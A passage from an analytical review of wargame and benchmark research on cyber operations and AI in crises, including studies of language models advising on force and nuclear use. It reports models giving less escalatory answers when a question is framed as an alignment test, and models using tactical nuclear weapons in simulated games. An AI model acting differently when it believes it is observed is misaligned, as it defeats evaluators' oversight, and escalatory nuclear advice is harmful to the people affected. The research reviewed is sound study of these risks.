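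That is nearly the opposite of an off-ramp. The games had no control groups, and the adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis changed between games, so they cannot isolate the effect of a cyber option. But the participants were closer to real decision makers than most of Valeriano and Jensen's were, and researchers did not give them a menu stating how severe a cyber operation was. Their caution may also reflect the period when the games were played. In the sixth game, a leader with a high tolerance for risk struck early with cyber attacks and followed them with a large conventional offensive. Schneider expected less restraint from the Trump administration, and in June 2019 it did use cyber operations after cancelling air strikes.

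In a later game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis. They varied whether a team could disable its rival's nuclear command with cyber operations and whether the rival could do the same to it. Each team faced a mild scenario and then one in which the rival had invaded and might use nuclear weapons first.

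No team used nuclear weapons in the mild scenario. In the severe one, 21 percent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that had both the cyber weapon and the weakness. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. A typical group had fewer than thirty teams, so these percentages represent only a handful of decisions. At least 82 percent of the teams that had the cyber weapon used it in the severe scenario, and about 30 percent of those without one included it in their plans anyway.

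Many players called the cyber weapon a less escalatory option, much as Valeriano and Jensen would expect. But they often used it to prepare or support attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Of 43 teams whose written plans for the severe scenario included such attacks, 19 combined the cyber weapon with strikes by other means, and only 4 planned strikes without it. These results are better evidence for the second hypothesis than Valeriano and Jensen's own game, but they count against the broader argument, because a leader may sincerely regard a cyber operation as mild while using it to make a much larger attack possible.

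The two experiments' findings can both be right because participants had different tools. Valeriano and Jensen gave participants a range of mostly limited operations, while Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave theirs an unusually powerful weapon with a high chance of success. Whether a cyber option calms a crisis probably depends on what it can do, and general claims about "cyber options" leave out that difference.

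Tantalus is an online game from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in which players face live opponents. Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024) describes how three players each lead a country for 12 to 18 rounds and compete for victory points. In each round they plan an action, exchange threats, revise their plans and then act. The pause for revision lets researchers see when a threat changes a player's mind.

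In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), Booth and Reddie analysed 394 games with 1,090 players. When threatened, players were as likely to abandon a planned cyber attack as a planned conventional one, but they threatened each other less often over cyber attacks. Threats of cyber retaliation changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did. An earlier paper on this research, *Wargames as Data* (2023), reported preliminary signs that players hesitated to make cyber threats that might reveal a capability. This supports the part of Valeriano and Jensen's theory in which states protect their tools by holding them back.

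Tantalus measures deterrence rather than substitution. A player's decision to drop a planned cyber attack after a threat does not show whether a cyber option would have replaced an air strike. The game was also open to the public, and people playing for points may take risks that a government would not.

CSIS, Jensen's think tank, has run games in which policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack on the United States. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that the players had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Harding told Congress in *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity* that the players could not agree on what counted as an act of war. One wanted a proportional response, though the group had not yet worked out what that would be.

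These games concern how a victim reacts, so they don't test whether cyber options restrain the side that has them. They do cast doubt on an assumption behind Valeriano and Jensen's menu. The menu gave participants a ready-made scale of severity, but policymakers in the CSIS games could not agree on one. Harding also wants the United States to announce that it may respond to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with economic or military measures. If other governments did the same, at least some cyber operations would become much less useful as off-ramps.

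### The rival who never answers

In Valeriano and Jensen's game, Green decides once and Purple never responds. Schneider and colleagues also left out a live opponent so that they could compare teams directly. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes the opponent's response, which matters most because whether a crisis escalates or cools depends on how each side interprets the other. A low escalation score shows that Green chose something the researchers considered mild, but Purple might consider it an attack.

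A mild response could also fail by looking too weak. Fischerkeller objects that reversible operations invite the opponent to push harder, an argument he bases on the work of Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, two of the main theorists of nuclear crises. He thinks this is especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders who believe the United States is in decline would see such a response as confirmation.

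Others see reversibility as an advantage. Max Smeets and Herb Lin argue that an opponent may be more willing to comply if it knows the damage can be undone. Fischerkeller replies that they did not have a crisis specifically in mind. In a 2019 article with Richard Harknett, he had himself called reversibility a virtue in everyday competition between states.

Fischerkeller's two objections to cyber operations in a crisis are also in tension. He warns that they are dangerous because their effects are hard to predict and may spread to civilian networks, but he also treats them as a sign of weak commitment. Schelling thought that a state could show resolve by taking a step that might get out of hand, so an operation with unpredictable effects may be reckless but is hard to see as a sign of weak commitment. Fischerkeller could answer that different operations carry different risks, which is probably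 true, but then neither objection applies to cyber operations in general.

The games provide a little evidence about how the targets of cyber operations respond. In Valeriano and Jensen's game, 200 participants received the cyber trigger, which put them in the position of a state that believes its rival has used a cyber operation. Of these, 77 had above-average escalation scores, compared with 71 of the 200 without the trigger, a difference well within the margin of error. In Schneider's six games, no American team retaliated for large cyber attacks, even though the organizers told the players who was responsible.

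Both results make it seem less likely that a cyber operation will provoke the other side. They don't refute Fischerkeller's argument, because a rival that ignores an operation may also be unimpressed by it. They also don't show how Purple would compare a cyber response with a show of force, because no one randomly assigned participants in Purple's position to face one or the other.

Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that their game covered a single interaction, that misperception remains a risk, and that they could not test whether nuclear weapons or different types of government influenced the results. They also warn that escalation becomes more likely when the target cannot respond by cyber means. In their game, participants who faced a cyber trigger and had no cyber options had above-average escalation scores more often than any other group (48 of 100).

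Tantalus comes closest to testing how the rival reacts. *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence*, a poster on the game's design by Kelvin, Goldblum, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), describes a planned comparison of how players respond to conventional, cyber and nuclear attacks. Players learned only after a delay who was behind some of the attacks. But the results Booth and Reddie report concern threats made before an attack. Comparing what players did after a cyber attack and after an equally damaging conventional one would give more direct evidence on whether cyber operations are off-ramps.

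## The same methods applied to artificial intelligence

Jensen and the Futures Lab used their cyber research to study artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 they ran crisis games adapted from Corcyra, a tabletop exercise built to study cyber escalation and competition between states. Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias reported the results in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* in June 2024. In 2025 Jensen and others tested what language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, advise governments to do, and used the cyber research to rate the severity of cyber operations.

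Other recent experiments on AI in crises also use two nuclear-armed rivals and a graded list of actions, but they did not necessarily borrow these from the cyber games. For example, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) adapted a list of 30 actions from Herman Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder.

### Three rounds against Purple

Players in the 2023 games again advised Green in a crisis with Purple. The researchers again assigned them to groups at random and gave them a graded menu of 24 responses, similar to the basic menu in the 2022 game. A third state, Orange, was Green's ally and had a maritime dispute with Purple.

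The main change was that the researchers varied what Green knew about Purple's use of AI in its armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign policy, instead of varying cyber triggers or response options. One group received an estimate of Purple's capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. All 29 players, spread over two sessions, had at least ten years of national security experience, so they were closer to real advisers than most participants in the 2022 game.

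The researchers scripted Purple's moves, so the crisis got worse whatever the players did.

| Round | Purple's move | What players decided | Differences between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a crisis with Orange | Three responses from the menu | None significant in instruments or severity |
| 2 | Fires missiles at two bases in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | A military response and a target | None significant in targets or perceived nuclear risk |
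| 3 | Strikes Orange and Green widely, hits Green's early-warning radars and threatens nuclear use | A military response and a target | Stronger conventional strikes when Purple's AI was unknown; none significant in perceived nuclear risk |

The two groups may have responded differently in the first round. Players who knew Purple's AI chose the mildest of six response levels 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group. Level 3 responses made up 36 percent of choices when the AI was known and 60 percent when it was unknown. CSIS interprets this as weak signalling by one group and probing by the other. But each player made three choices and there were six levels to compare, so the differences could be due to chance. The percentages also imply about 77 choices in total, although 29 players should have made 87.

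In the second round, players chose which part of Purple's battle network to attack: its sensors, communications, computers, commanders or weapons. Those who didn't know Purple's AI capabilities leaned towards hitting its weapons. They debated using cyber operations to weaken Purple's forces but preferred a physical strike because it was quick and visible, and they thought it would show resolve without much risk of escalation. This fits Valeriano and Jensen's view that cyber operations are weak substitutes and most useful early in a crisis. By this stage Purple had killed people, and these players wanted to send a clearer signal than a cyber operation could.

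The only significant difference came in the third round. Players who knew Purple's AI capabilities chose limited strikes and talked about leaving Purple a way to back down. Those who didn't know them struck harder, though without nuclear weapons, and argued that "escalating to de-escalate" would make up for what they didn't know.

### What 29 players can show

CSIS treated the null results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory and concluded that AI is "as likely to play a stabilizing role as it is a destabilizing role". The games were too small to support this conclusion.

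With 14 or 15 players per group, a comparison of averages has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average.) For a difference of half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call medium-sized, the chance is about one in four. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the margin of error would have been about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction. A game with 29 players would fail about six times in seven to detect even the 15-point effect that cyber options had on escalation scores in the 2022 game.

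Another problem, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that every player faced a rival with AI and none had an AI system to consult. The games therefore tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. CSIS acknowledges part of this and suggests that future games include a rival with no AI. It also says that there were few observations, that differences in age, gender and experience could have affected the results, and that more players should come from outside the United States.

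The statistically significant result in the third round is also uncertain. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. If the result is real, uncertainty about a rival's AI led experienced people to strike harder, which suggests danger and fits poorly with CSIS's even-handed conclusion.

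The much larger game by Schneider and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about a technology leads to escalation or restraint. It found more restraint among cyber-armed teams whose own nuclear command was vulnerable. The two games do not contradict each other, because worrying about one's own weakness may have a different effect from not knowing a rival's strength. But the difference in their results makes it risky to draw a general rule about uncertainty from one small group of players.

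### Language models as foreign policy advisers

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, instead of human players, on 400 scenarios. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that lets researchers compare models. Jensen, Ian Reynolds and Atalan built this one with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and is listed as a funder on CSIS's *Futures Lab* page.

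The researchers divided the scenarios equally among escalation, intervention abroad, international cooperation and alliances. In one, a state rejects an old border treaty and must decide whether to accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. They wrote each scenario for unnamed states and then inserted real ones, which produced 66,473 questions. They averaged the answers within each scenario first, so that a scenario with many pairs of countries would not dominate the results. The questions had no correct answers, because the aim was to measure what each model tended to recommend.

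The models differed most on escalation. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B each chose force more than 40 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so about 15 percent of the time. Models from the same company could also differ. With three options, the smaller Llama model chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one.

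The advice also depended on which country received it. In the two-option scenarios, Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only scenarios that all five countries shared, so it does not seem to arise because some countries were given more dangerous situations. The researchers suggest that the models' training texts may explain it, but they could not test this.

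These findings show that the choice of model could change the advice a government receives, but they cover models from 2024 and don't show how current models behave. Jensen and colleagues kept most of the scenarios private because they planned to rerun them on newer models, but they don't seem to have published a rerun.

### Cyber action as the middle option

About half of the escalation scenarios also had a three-option version, in which models could use force, avoid it, or choose a middle course such as a threat or a show of force. Jensen and colleagues put cyber operations in this middle category, citing Kreps and Schneider's survey research and the 2024 article in which Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt reported that cyber options reduce escalation.

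The benchmark counts a model's advice to use a cyber operation as moderate, whatever the operation does. This rule is the clearest influence of the cyber studies on the AI work, and it turns one of their conclusions into an assumption. In the 2019 survey, some respondents who wanted to escalate chose a cyber attack on the systems that command nuclear weapons. The benchmark would put that advice in the same category as a verbal warning. It therefore cannot show that cyber operations escalate a crisis.

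It also cannot test substitution between cyber operations and shows of force, because it puts both in one category and a model that switched from one to the other would get the same score.

The researchers noticed that some models avoided extreme answers when they had a middle option. Gemini was among the more escalatory models when given two options, but it mostly chose the middle one when given three. The middle option may have served as an off-ramp, but as in the survey experiments, a longer list of options could by itself reduce the share of escalatory answers.

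### Nuclear threats and unstable answers

In August 2026, most of the same CSIS researchers and Scale AI published a separate test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses in total.

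In a crisis, models could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Because none of these is a cyber operation, the new benchmark does not rely on the earlier assumption about the severity of cyber operations, but it cannot help test it.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its responses to the crisis scenarios. Threats were more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. This rate averaged 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. This does not reverse the 2025 finding, because the earlier benchmark measured the use of force and this one counts nuclear threats and use. The researchers called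 differences between countries biases in 2025 but were more cautious in 2026, because a state that relies on early nuclear threats may have strategic reasons for them.

The answers often changed when the questions were repeated. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once could therefore get a recommendation that the model would not give again.

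The wording of a test can matter even more. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers averaged 20.7. Adding one sentence that described the question as a test of alignment with human values lowered the overall average to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the nuclear benchmark also tested, went from 26.8 to almost zero. With the added sentence, models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. The nuclear benchmark did not include this sentence, but models may still treat its multiple-choice questions as a test. The low rate of nuclear use could therefore make the models look more restrained than they would be in real work.

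### Models that play each other

Like Green in the cyber games, the models in these benchmarks made a decision without facing a rival who reacted to it. In Payne's study at King's College London, three models played 21 games as leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose their actions simultaneously, so they could bluff.

Both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The models could also choose from eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them did. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way.

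GPT-5.2 took part in both the nuclear benchmark and Payne's games. The two rates measure different things, since the benchmark counts single answers and Payne counts whether something happened at any point in a game that could last 40 turns. Still, the model almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but often used nuclear weapons in the games, where it had an opponent and could win or lose. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

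Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the games cause it instead. In their own game, models playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found ways to de-escalate, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

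League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the question. They also let models write their own moves, while Payne had them choose from a menu, so they don't know which difference between the games mattered. Valeriano and Jensen's menus raised a similar problem. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. That would be a much better test than comparing games that differ in several ways at once.

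None of this shows how people would behave. Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide evidence about models, and that wargames exist to study human judgment. League and Dawson would define wargames more broadly, because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. On either view, a model's choices cannot substitute for a human rival's reaction to a cyber operation.

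### Do the risks come from people or from models?

Jensen has argued publicly that the danger lies mainly in how people use AI in a crisis. In the 2024 report, Jensen, Atalan and Macias wrote that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and urged the national security community to stop worrying about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They wanted officials to learn what AI can and cannot do, and governments to run more experiments and discuss limits on attacks against the computers a rival uses to help make decisions.

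His later work is more cautious about the models. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues wrote that using off-the-shelf models for major security decisions is high risk without strong efforts to correct their biases, and recommended testing and retraining them for each institution. In 2026 they wrote that they do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions. The Futures Lab still publishes on the subject, and CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* page lists a January 2026 report by Jensen and Erica Lonergan, *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*.

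The benchmarks are evidence that AI itself poses some risk. If two models give a government different advice about using force, part of the risk comes from the model. Jensen and colleagues reply that people design and train these systems. That is true, but the officer who asks for advice in a crisis usually had no part in designing or training the model.

Some evidence suggests that users can reduce the risk. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's wargame and substantially reduced escalation by the models. But Jensen's studies do not test the claim about how people use AI, because the players in 2023 had no AI to consult and the benchmarks tested models without human participants. An experiment could use the strengths of the original cyber games by giving only some officials an AI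 adviser in the Green and Purple crisis.

Research outside the Futures Lab gives better support for Jensen's concern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) reviews experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In one, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when other reliable evidence contradicted it. Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest while a technology is new and its users overrate it. Later they may trust it too little and ignore it when it could have exposed a false warning of attack.

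Horowitz agrees with Jensen that psychology and organisations will matter more than the technology, but thinks there is too little evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His view is a fairer summary of the evidence than the claim that AI is as likely to stabilise as to destabilise.

Horowitz also expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The 2023 games gave both Green and Purple that ability. The games therefore tested conditions in which Horowitz would least expect danger, and left out the more vulnerable states, such as North Korea or Pakistan, that might be most tempted to automate.
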